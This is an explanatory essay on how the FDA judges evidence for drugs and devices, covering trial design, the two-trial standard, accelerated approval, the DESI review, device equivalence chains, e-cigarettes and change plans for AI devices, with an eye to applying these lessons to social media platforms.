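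The FDA first published its criteria in September 1969, when it was re-examining thousands of older drugs and had to tell their makers what would count as proof. The Delaware court struck the rule down because the agency had not invited comments. The agency then published a proposal, took comments, and issued much the same rule in May 1970. The court upheld it that October.

The 1970 rule required a study to have a clear objective, to enroll patients who had the condition in question, and to assign them to groups in a way that minimized bias. The study also had to compare the drug with a control, using one of four recognized methods. Its report had to explain how the researchers observed the results and guarded against bias, and to summarize the analysis. The manufacturers agreed that these were sound principles for new drugs but wanted them as guidelines. Latchum called them minimal requirements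 and pointed out that a study could meet them all and still reach a wrong answer.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). Hynson sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, and first defended it with a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA withdrew its approval without holding a hearing. The justices agreed with the agency that doctors' beliefs about a drug are "treacherous", however sincere. They also agreed that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company with no evidence that appeared to meet the rule. Hynson still got a hearing because a majority thought it had submitted enough to earn one. After the ruling, though, doctors' testimony alone could not keep a doubtful drug on sale.

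### What each part of a trial prevents

The modern rule, the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), states that the purpose of a trial is to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences. Each part of the trial's design deals with a different influence.

A control group, like the one in the suzetrigine trials, helps researchers separate a drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Some people also feel better after taking a pill with no drug in it, and giving the control group a placebo accounts for that too. Where a placebo would mean leaving a serious illness untreated, researchers can compare the new drug with an established one. But if the two groups do equally well, it could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The rule allows comparison with past patients only in special cases, such as cancers that almost always kill, or general anesthetics,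 whose effect is obvious.

Random assignment prevents the treated and untreated groups from differing systematically at the start. Suppose a disease has a mild form, from which 80% of patients recover, and a severe form, from which 40% recover, and that a new drug does nothing. Doctors who are nervous about the drug give it to 80 mild patients and 20 severe ones, and leave 20 mild and 80 severe patients untreated. In the treated group 72 of 100 recover, compared with 48 of 100 in the untreated group, so the drug appears to have cured 24 people. If a computer had assigned the patients at random, each group would have had about 50 of each kind, and about 60 would have recovered in both. Researchers can adjust for severity if they have measured it, but randomization also balances, on average, the differences nobody has thought of.

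Blinding keeps people's expectations out of the results. A patient who knows she has the real drug may report less pain, and a doctor who knows may read an ambiguous scan more favorably. The FDA's 2026 draft guide describes how blinding can fail even in a well-designed trial. If a drug has a noticeable side effect, patients can guess which group they are in. If the endpoint is the distance they can walk in six minutes, patients who think they have the drug may try harder.

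Fixing a trial's endpoint in advance prevents researchers from searching the results for a favorable outcome. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective on each, the chance that it looks effective on at least one is about 40%. A company that could choose its endpoint afterwards could then present the drug as effective. So a company names its main endpoint and its method of analysis in the protocol, before anyone has seen the data. The same problem arises when any company watches dozens of metrics on a dashboard and chooses among them after seeing the results.

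Even a randomized, blinded, placebo-controlled trial can mislead if many patients drop out. If those who feel no benefit leave the drug group, the ones who remain will look well. According to the draft guide, such a trial may not count as well-controlled if the missing data could bias the result.

### One chance in forty

Even a perfect trial can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on a disease from which half of patients recover on their own, with 200 patients in the drug group and 200 in the comparison group. On average, 100 people will recover in each group, but the numbers will rarely be equal. In about one in 40 such trials, the drug group will come out ahead by 20 or more, for example with 110 recoveries against 90. One in 40 is the conventional 2.5% limit, so the drug's apparent benefit would count as real.

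A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial. If the FDA asks for two, the drug's chance of passing both is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

Congress wrote "investigations" in the law, in the plural but without a number, and the agency generally read this as a call for at least two trials. *The Rumored Shift to a One Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence*, from Berry Consultants, a firm that designs trials, describes the two-trial standard as an expectation that became firmer over decades but was never a strict mandate.

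The figure of 1 in 1,600 accounts only for luck. Two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, so in its draft guide the FDA prefers two that differ, such as one in diabetics who only diet and exercise and another in diabetics already on several drugs. The figure also applies only if the company ran just two trials. If it ran ten trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance that both would look good is about 1 in 41, almost the same as for a company that ran a single trial. That is one reason the FDA wants to see every study.

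How much the second trial matters depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage really work. The table below takes 1,000 such drugs and assumes that each trial has a 90% chance (a common target) of detecting a drug that works.

| Drugs out of 1,000 that really work | Working drugs that pass one trial | Useless drugs that pass one trial | Working drugs that pass two trials | Useless drugs that pass two trials |
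|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 12.5 | 405 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 270 | 17.5 | 243 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 90 | 22.5 | 81 | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, one in five of the drugs that pass a single trial is useless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that pass two. But a second trial takes more money and time, and one in ten of the working drugs that passed the first trial fails the second. The FDA roughly estimates that 25 to 30% of drugs pass Phase 3, which suggests that reality is near the middle row, where about one in 16 of the drugs that pass a single trial would be useless.

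### One trial as the default

In 1997 Congress amended the law to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", which could include data on drugs of the same class or laboratory work on how the drug acts. Approvals of cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases came to rely heavily on this provision.

Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, made a single pivotal trial the agency's default requirement. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. They accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials, but say it assumes that companies test inert substances and know little about them. They argue that companies now know what a drug does in the body before they begin a large trial, and can check whether it changes the right things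 in the blood or the tumor. They also say that counting trials distracts from quality, because a second trial does not help if both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, and reviewers with only one trial to examine can make sure it is a good one. A final-stage trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million, so dropping the second would save companies a good deal of money, as well as time. The agency may still ask for two trials, for instance if it is unclear how a drug works or if the endpoint is a surrogate.

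The point about quality is right, but it is a reason to run better trials, not evidence that a second good one adds little. The claim about biology is harder to accept. Nearly every drug that enters Phase 3 has a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results, and most still fail there. If mechanisms were as reliable as Prasad and Makary suggest, far more would succeed. Their example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. It greatly improved survival, and a drug that powerful would pass a second trial too. The second trial matters for drugs with modest effects, which are much more common.

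According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that the policy drove out at least one high-ranking official. In a German journal on prescribing, Wiedemann (2026) warned that approval on thin evidence could put ineffective or harmful drugs on the market, but acknowledged that overly strict rules delay urgently needed treatments.

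AJMC, a journal on managed care, observed that the change matters most for common diseases. A second trial is easiest to fill for those diseases, and a useless drug for one of them would reach the most people. A second trial also gives the agency more evidence about safety. If 1,000 people have taken a drug that seriously harms one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them suffered that harm. With 2,000 people, the chance is 86%.

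One large trial can replace two without losing statistical protection if the agency sets a stricter threshold. A company could put all the patients from two ordinary trials into one, and would have to show a result that luck would produce only once in 1,600 times. A useless drug would be no more likely to pass than under the two-trial rule, and a working drug's chance of passing would rise from 81% to about 91%. But only a separate trial is likely to expose hidden flaws in the first, such as a clinic inventing its data or the patients being unusual in some way.

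The FDA moved some way toward this position in June 2026, when it put the policy into the revised draft guide. The guide says a single trial at the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough where scientists understand a disease or a drug's mechanism poorly. The FDA expects a company with one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence from other good trials or a "highly persuasive" result, preferably on an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm. *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the 2019 draft called two trials "more convincing" than one and that the new one omits this. For severe diseases with no good treatment, the FDA allows a threshold looser than 2.5%, much as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat had proposed.

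So the written policy is more cautious than the announcement. It is also easy to change, because a draft guide binds neither the agency nor the companies, and Congress has not made a single trial the standard. A new commissioner may disagree with the policy, and the White House has had trouble finding one. In November 2026 it withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, after support among Republican senators wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support from Senate* (2026).

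### Quicker measurements and AIDS

Surrogate endpoints also make trials quicker, but they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned about 1,500 survivors whose extra beats these drugs had already suppressed to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths even though they suppressed the extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

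A surrogate can fail in several ways. It may be only a sign of the disease, so changing it does nothing. The drug may improve the surrogate but cause harm in another way, as happened here. Or the improvement may be real but too small for patients to notice. Only trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome can show whether the surrogate predicts the outcome.

AIDS made the case for surrogates urgent, although the first AIDS drug, AZT, did not need one. In a trial of 282 very sick patients, 19 people on placebo died and only one on AZT, so the researchers stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987. But AZT was toxic and its benefit wore off, and thousands of people could not expect to survive the years it normally took to approve a new drug. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters organized by the direct-action group ACT UP surrounded the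 FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded faster approval and an end to trials that gave dying people placebos.

Ten days after the protest, the FDA published rules that called for broad scientific judgment in weighing evidence on drugs for life-threatening diseases. It must have been drafting them well before the protest. In 1991 it approved a second AIDS drug, didanosine, largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys.

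In December 1992 the agency made this practice a general rule, called accelerated approval. A drug for a serious illness can go on sale if it offers something existing treatments do not and improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The evidence that the drug improves the surrogate has to meet the normal standard, but it remains uncertain whether the surrogate predicts a real benefit, so the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails or the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

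Soon afterwards, an AIDS trial showed that a drug could improve a blood test result without helping patients live longer. Concorde, a British, Irish and French study, compared starting AZT at once with waiting for symptoms in 1,749 people who had HIV but felt well. Those who started at once kept higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. Some activists changed their minds about fast approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, until a large trial had shown what it did for patients.

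The new drugs worked very well in combination, and the FDA approved them years earlier than if it had waited for survival data. Researchers also found a better surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood, which predicted illness and death well enough for the agency to accept it for ordinary approval too. For HIV, accelerated approval did what its supporters hoped, but it had some advantages that other diseases lack. Patients died soon enough for researchers to find out within a few years whether a surrogate was reliable, and organized, well-informed patients pressed companies to finish their trials.

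### Confirmatory trials that came late

Once a drug is on sale, a company has little reason to hurry with a trial that might end its sales. Patients also have little reason to join, since they might get a placebo when they could get the drug from their own doctor. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general found that, of 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third had at least one trial past its original deadline.

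Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long the process can take even when the company does run the trial. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because a trial of 463 women had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency took as a sign that babies would be healthier. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no reduction in early births and no improvement in babies' health. The company contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, and pregnant women continued to receive it until the approval ended in April 2023.

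Under accelerated approval, as under Lubin and Iyer's proposal for platforms, a company releases its product first and must provide evidence afterwards. The record of accelerated approval suggests that companies do not reliably meet this requirement unless someone enforces it. Platforms would have less excuse for delay than drug companies, since they can run a test in weeks without recruiting anyone, but they would have the same reason to put off a test they expect to fail.

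### Aduhelm

The most disputed use of accelerated approval was for Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears the brain of amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in people with the disease. Many scientists think amyloid helps cause Alzheimer's, but earlier drugs that targeted it had not helped patients.

Biogen ran two trials of the same design, with about 1,640 patients in each, and measured memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale for 18 months. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Some months later, with more data, it announced that one of them had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a slowing of 22%. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

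An advisory committee voted heavily against relying on the favorable trial of Aduhelm. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval, because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. It gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Three members of the committee resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms.

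Accelerated approval exists for cases in which nobody yet knows how a drug affects the outcome that matters. Biogen had already measured that outcome twice, in more than 3,000 people, and got conflicting results. The FDA relied on a surrogate, plaque removal, because the better evidence was unclear, which is much harder to justify than relying on it because the better evidence would take years to collect. The agency's defenders could say that Alzheimer's patients had almost no other options and that the drug sharply reduced plaque. The case also showed the value of requiring two trials, because Aduhelm would have looked like a clear success if Biogen had run only the favorable one.

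The surrogate had some value. In a later trial of about 1,800 patients, lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 0.45 points over 18 months. Lecanemab received full approval in July 2023, though specialists still disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of that size. Nobody will find out whether Aduhelm does as well, because Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial. Few people had taken Aduhelm, which Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, refused to pay for outside clinical trials.

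In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must now report on their trials' progress about every 180 days, and an internal FDA council monitors the program. These changes address late trials like the ones the inspector general found, but they would not have prevented the Aduhelm decision, which depended on how far the agency was willing to trust a surrogate.

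### How many drugs take a faster route

Accelerated approval is one of several expedited programs. Thomas Hwang, a physician who studies drug regulation at Harvard, told a House committee that 33 of the 46 novel drugs the FDA's drug center approved in 2025, or 72%, used at least one of them (Hwang 2026, *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, quoting the FDA's count). That figure is easy to misread because some of these programs, such as priority review, only speed up the agency's work and do not change what a company has to prove. RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025* lists 21 drugs with priority review and 11 with accelerated approval, so only about a quarter of the year's new drugs reached patients with a confirmatory trial still required.

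Cancer drugs come to market on the least evidence. In preliminary work, Hwang's team found that about a third of the new cancer drugs approved from 2018 to 2025 relied on a Phase 1 trial as their main evidence, and that this share did not change over the period. Surrogates are also common outside the accelerated program. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study of two decades of approvals of cancer drugs for adults. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to further uses based on a surrogate, and regular approval does not carry the accelerated program's requirement to confirm that patients benefit.

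## Products already on sale and products that keep changing

The FDA's rules for new drugs are meant for products that are not yet on sale and whose formulas will stay the same once they are. Social media meets neither condition. More than three billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and the company's engineers change those apps constantly. The FDA has more relevant experience with old drugs, medical devices and e-cigarettes, which people were already using when the agency first had to judge them. It has also begun to let makers of AI-enabled devices change their products within limits agreed in advance.

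### Four thousand drugs already in pharmacies

When the 1962 law began to require proof that drugs work, about 4,000 drugs that had passed only a safety review were on sale. Companies also sold thousands of copies, known as "me-too" drugs, often without applying to the FDA. By 1969 there were an estimated five me-too drugs for every drug with an application. Congress gave manufacturers two years to find evidence of effectiveness, but the FDA made little progress until James Goddard became commissioner in 1966.

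Goddard hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to judge the drugs because the FDA did not have enough staff. Herder and Cortez (2022) add in *A “DESI” for Devices?* that the FDA's staff also lacked the standing to defend unpopular withdrawals. The project became known as the Drug Efficacy Study, and the FDA's work to act on its findings became known as Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI).

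The Academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into 30 panels, each covering a field such as allergy or psychiatry. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, companies had 60 days to send their labels, five to ten key references and any unpublished data. The FDA later extended the deadline by most of a year. The panels also searched the FDA's files and the medical literature, but they ran no trials.

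Panels rated each claim separately as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective", so a drug sold for three conditions got three ratings. They also used the rating "effective, but", which was unclear enough that the Academy held a conference about it in 1971, according to its archive, *The Drug Efficacy Study*.

The panels finished their reports between October 1967 and April 1969. They examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in the Hynson case. They found only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed. Many others stayed on sale for fewer uses. According to a widely repeated tally from 1984, 2,225 products were found effective, 1,051 were found not effective and 167 were still undecided.

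Companies fought back in court. Panalba, one of the Upjohn Company's most popular products, combined two antibiotics, and a panel rated it "ineffective as a fixed combination". Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that the study had also called it hazardous. When the FDA moved to take Panalba off the market, Upjohn sued in its home town of Kalamazoo, Michigan, but lost on appeal in 1970.

The larger dispute was over hearings. A single drug application filled about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and holding a full hearing for every doubtful drug would have taken the FDA many years. The Hynson ruling let the agency deny hearings to companies without proper evidence and apply a finding about one drug to all its copies. Otherwise, the justices reasoned, competitors could keep selling the same drug while the agency pursued one manufacturer at a time. In a companion case, the U.S. Supreme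 Court ruled that a drug that had once gone through the 1938 process could not claim an exemption for old products.

The panels took less than three years, but the FDA has still not finished acting on their reports. The American Public Health Association sued the agency over the delay. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), the federal district court in Washington found that the FDA had yet to evaluate 814 of the 2,824 reports. Companies could keep selling a drug rated "probably effective" for 12 more months while they looked for evidence, and a drug rated "possibly effective" for six. The FDA left some drugs on the market even though their makers had missed the deadline to ask for a hearing. The judge ruled that the FDA could not extend the two years Congress had allowed, and that the court should set it a deadline.

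One of the last cases was decided only this year. Syntho Pharmaceuticals had asked in 2003 for a hearing on Syntest, a hormone combination for menopausal symptoms. The FDA wrote in 2011 and again in 2025 to ask whether the company still wanted one, and Syntho withdrew its request in August 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). The agency ruled against the drug in May 2026 but has since postponed the ruling's effective date twice, most recently in August, according to ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use* (2026). The FDA still lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines, and lets companies sell the drugs involved until it decides.

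The companies benefited from delay, as they do when confirmatory trials run late. A similar review of existing platform features would need an enforced deadline for removing features that lack supporting evidence.

While the cases dragged on, the FDA required companies to print the drug efficacy study's ratings on their labels, so a doctor could see that a drug was only "possibly effective" for a given use (Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising*, 2001). Companies could keep selling the drugs. This labeling requirement is the part of the study that most resembles required measurement with outside review.

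The study was also a one-time audit. The FDA moved nonprescription drugs into a separate review in 1972, and a panel there accepted phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold pills. In 2023 another panel of outside experts concluded unanimously that phenylephrine does not work when swallowed, and in 2024 the FDA proposed removing it. Undark's *A Decongestant Debate That Won’t Clear Up* (2026) reports that experts see little precedent for the agency systematically looking for approved drugs that don't work. Hall (2025), a law review note, attributes this to incentives, since nobody gains from paying for a study that would show an old drug is useless.

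### The Dalkon Shield and the older device

Before 1976 a company could sell most medical devices without showing the FDA any evidence. The A.H. Robins Company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus, in January 1971. Its inventor had reported that only 1.1% of users became pregnant in a year, but he had followed the 640 women in his study for an average of less than six months. The real rate was several times higher. The string was made of many fine filaments inside a sheath and drew bacteria up into the uterus. More than two million American women used the Shield before Robins stopped selling it in the United States in 1974. Thousands had serious infections, many became infertile, and more than a dozen died, mostly after infected miscarriages.

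The Medical Device Amendments of May 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk, much as a government study group had recommended in 1970. Class I contains simple products such as tongue depressors, which mostly must meet general rules on manufacturing and labeling. Class II contains devices such as powered wheelchairs, which must also meet requirements specific to their type. Class III contains the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, which need premarket approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

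Devices already on sale could stay on the market. To avoid putting newcomers at a disadvantage, Congress let a company sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device, and the FDA "clears" it if the agency agrees that the two are equivalent. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. It may use different technology if the company shows that it is as safe and effective and raises no new kinds of safety questions. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court reported that premarket approval took an average of 1,200 hours of the agency's time, while an equivalence review took 20.

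The older device may itself have entered the market by equivalence, so companies can build long chains of devices. Each may differ only slightly from the one before, while the last differs a great deal from the first, and perhaps none has been through a trial. Surgeons were using synthetic mesh to repair abdominal hernias before 1976. In the 1990s the FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling for women with incontinence, as equivalent to older mesh. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen in 1999 because of injuries, but the FDA had already cleared other slings based on their similarity to it, and these stayed on sale. Companies later sold mesh for repairing pelvic organs through the vagina. In 2019, after many thousands of women had reported pain and other injuries, the FDA ordered the last companies making mesh for that use to stop selling it.

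The ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, reached patients the same way. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, could sell it without first running a clinical trial. In 2013, researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. About one in eight of the hips needed replacing within five years, and the company recalled them in 2010. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. But the law let older types of Class III device, and new devices equivalent to them, use the easier route until the FDA issued a rule requiring evidence. The FDA did not issue that rule for these hips until 2016, forty years after the law passed.

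The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an arm of the National Academies, to examine the system. Its 2011 report concluded that equivalence could not be made into a test of safety and effectiveness, because nobody had systematically tested the devices at the start of the chains. It advised the FDA to replace the process instead of modifying it. The committee added that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe, as nobody had collected the evidence to judge their safety. The FDA replied that it did not want to abolish the process, and most devices that it examines before sale still go through it.

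Herder and Cortez want a new version of the Drug Efficacy Study for devices, with outside experts gathering and judging evidence from everyday use. They expect manufacturers to sue. Some lower courts have recently accepted very weak evidence as "substantial". If such evidence were enough to win a company a full hearing, the new program would lose the speed that the Hynson ruling gave the old one.

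A platform running an ordinary A/B test likewise checks whether a new version is no worse than the last one. The history of medical devices shows what can happen when a company makes this comparison correctly many times in a row without ever testing the original.

### E-cigarettes and the health of everyone

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Under the law, the agency must decide whether selling a new product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to consider the whole population, including people who don't use the product, so it weighs the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that others will start.

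Suppose a fruit-flavored e-cigarette leads 10,000 smokers to switch, and each gains five years of life. It also attracts 40,000 teenagers who would not have used nicotine, and each loses half a year. The population gains 50,000 years and loses 20,000, a net gain of 30,000. Now suppose a tobacco-flavored version, sold instead, would lead 8,000 smokers to switch and attract only 5,000 teenagers. The population would gain 40,000 years and lose 2,500, a net gain of 37,500. The fruit-flavored product passes when judged alone but fails when compared with the tobacco-flavored one.

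E-cigarettes had been on sale for years when the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016. The agency let companies keep selling them while they prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the application deadline to 2022. The share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from about 12% in 2017 to about 28% in 2019. Pediatricians' groups sued, and a federal judge in Maryland imposed an earlier deadline, which fell in September 2020.

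Companies submitted applications for more than six million products by that date. The number was large because the FDA counts each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size as a separate product. A shop that mixes 100 flavors in six strengths and five sizes has 3,000 products. One company applied for about 4.5 million. To get through the applications, reviewers checked whether those for flavored products contained a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or comparably strong evidence that the flavor helped smokers switch more than tobacco flavor did. Almost none did, and within a year the agency had refused applications for millions of products.

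Two makers of flavored liquids argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied, since its earlier guidance had suggested such long studies might not be necessary. A federal appeals court agreed. In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision, finding the refusals consistent enough with what the agency had told applicants. It sent the appeals court the narrower question of whether it mattered that the FDA had not read the companies' plans for keeping the products away from minors. As in the Hynson case half a century earlier, the Court let the agency handle a huge number of products by first checking for a minimum kind of evidence.

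The FDA won in court but still did not control the market. By July 2025 it had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, while shops across the country sold thousands of unauthorized ones, many disposable vapes from China. Vaping among high-school students fell to about 8% in 2024, though the pandemic and a higher legal age for buying tobacco probably contributed.

The population standard suits social media better than the drug standard does, because a feature that adults like may harm teenagers, and one person's posts affect people who never chose to see them. The flood of applications shows why a product needs to be defined carefully. If each version of a ranking formula counted as a new product, a single platform could overwhelm a regulator with applications.

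### Updating a device within agreed limits

A company that changes a cleared device must notify the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The company makes that judgment itself and records its reasons. This arrangement can fail badly. Ethicon, another Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its Prolift pelvic mesh in 2005 after deciding that it was close enough to a mesh the FDA had already cleared. The agency learned of this about two years later and cleared Prolift in 2008.

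Software makes the problem worse, because an AI system can improve each time its maker retrains it on new data, and each new review might take months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan, in the way the plan describes, without applying again.

In December 2024 the FDA finalized its guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices. A company's plan should list the intended changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might require every new version to catch at least 90% of the strokes in each age group, in a set of scans the software has never seen, without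 more false alarms than before. If a version catches only 87%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumors, it needs a new submission, because that is a different use.

Congress also prevented a series of small updates from changing the standard for the next company. A competitor claiming equivalence to the stroke software must compare its product with the version that the FDA reviewed, without any of the changes made under the plan.

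The plans work because a device has a narrow job and an agreed measure of performance, such as how accurately it detects strokes on scans. The FDA also piloted a broader approach in which it would have judged a software company's general competence and then reviewed its individual products less. Three senators questioned whether the law allowed this, and in 2022 the agency ended the pilot after concluding that it would need new powers from Congress.

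### Which weekly changes would need review

Suppose a platform releases 50 changes a week, or 2,600 a year. At 20 hours per change for an equivalence review, the regulator would need about 29 full-time reviewers for that one company. At 1,200 hours per change for a more thorough review, it would need more than 1,700. The regulator could quickly compare every change with the previous version, but that kind of review failed to stop the ASR hip. It could thoroughly review only a few changes a year, so the rules have to specify which ones.

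The device rules suggest a way to choose. A change that only fixes a bug or closes a security hole usually needs no new submission. A change that serves the existing purpose within agreed limits can go ahead under a plan. A new purpose, or a new group of users, requires a review. Drug rules add a useful asymmetry, since a company can strengthen a safety warning at once and get the FDA's consent afterwards. Applied to a platform, these rules might work like this:

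| Change | Under premarket approval with a change plan | Under required measurement with outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug or security hole | Release at once | Release and keep a record |
| Routine retraining of the ranking software | Release if agreed measures, such as teenagers' reports of unwanted contact, stay within limits | Release and include the results in the regular report |
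| New goal for the ranking, as in Facebook's 2018 change | Wait for the regulator | Release and report the full test |
| Opening a feature to children | Wait for the regulator | Release and report results for children separately |
| Reducing the spread of reshared posts during unrest | Release at once, then notify | Release and include the results in the regular report |

Someone still has to decide which row a change belongs in. If the platform decides, as device makers do, outsiders need to see which changes it treated as minor, or they will learn of mistakes as late as the FDA learned of Prolift. A platform could also abuse the row for emergencies by describing almost any change to its ranking as a safety measure.

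Small changes can add up even if each one stays within its limits. Suppose a plan forbids any change that raises bullying reports by more than 1% over the previous version, and each of 50 changes raises them by 0.5%. All 50 pass, but together they raise bullying reports by 28%. An ordinary A/B test might not detect a 0.5% change at all. The remedy is to compare new versions with a fixed earlier version, as Congress chose to do for device plans. Platforms can do this by keeping a holdout group of users on an old version for months, and a rule could limit the total difference as well as each step.

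Comparing new versions of a product with a fixed older version does not show whether the older version was harmless. Autoplay, infinite scrolling and public counts of likes were in use long before anyone proposed a rule, much as the 4,000 drugs and the artificial hips were already on sale in 1962 and 1976. Reviewers could judge these features one type at a time and apply each finding to every platform that uses the feature, as the FDA did with me-too drugs. Under required measurement, the findings would be published, like the ratings on drug labels. Under an approval rule, companies would have to remove any feature that failed, which would give them a strong reason to ask for a hearing.

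## How the FDA watches a drug after approval

A review of platform features already in use would have to find harms that nobody noticed when the features were new. The FDA has the same task with every drug it approves, because only a few thousand volunteers take a drug before approval and some harms appear only afterwards, when millions of patients may take it. The FDA's collection and review of evidence after approval is called post-market surveillance. For decades this mostly meant reading reports from companies and doctors, until the painkiller Vioxx showed how much those reports could miss.

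### Harms too rare or too common for a trial

A drug may cause liver failure even if none of the 3,000 people who take it in trials develop the condition. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 avoid liver failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%.

If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that risk, a trial of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases, which statisticians conventionally treat as the limit of what luck can explain. For any trial with more than about 30 patients and no cases, the highest plausible risk is roughly three divided by the number of patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) applied this "rule of three" to surgeons who had reported no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels in their keyhole operations.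 The smallest series had so few patients that the true rate could have been as high as 12 in 100.

For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, 100 of them for a full year. By the rule of three, a harm seen in none of the 1,500 could still have a risk as high as 1 in 500. A harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3 in 100 patients without appearing in the trials. The European Union approves many drugs after testing on fewer people. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) found a median of 1,787 people for ordinary drugs approved there from 2011 to 2023, and 333 for drugs for rare diseases. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years since 2017.

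Trials tend to leave out the patients most likely to be harmed, such as very old people, pregnant women and people who take several other drugs.

A harm can also escape notice because it is common. The table compares three invented drugs that each make one extra person in 1,000 ill. The last column assumes researchers want a 90% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 2.5% significance threshold, except for liver failure, where a single case would raise suspicion.

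| Illness the drug causes | Cases among 3,000 people without the drug | Cases among 3,000 people with it | People needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure, which almost nobody gets otherwise | 0 | 3 | 3,000 taking the drug |
| Heart attack, which 1% get anyway | 30 | 33 | About 220,000 in each group |
| Depression, which 10% get anyway | 300 | 303 | About 1.9 million in each group |

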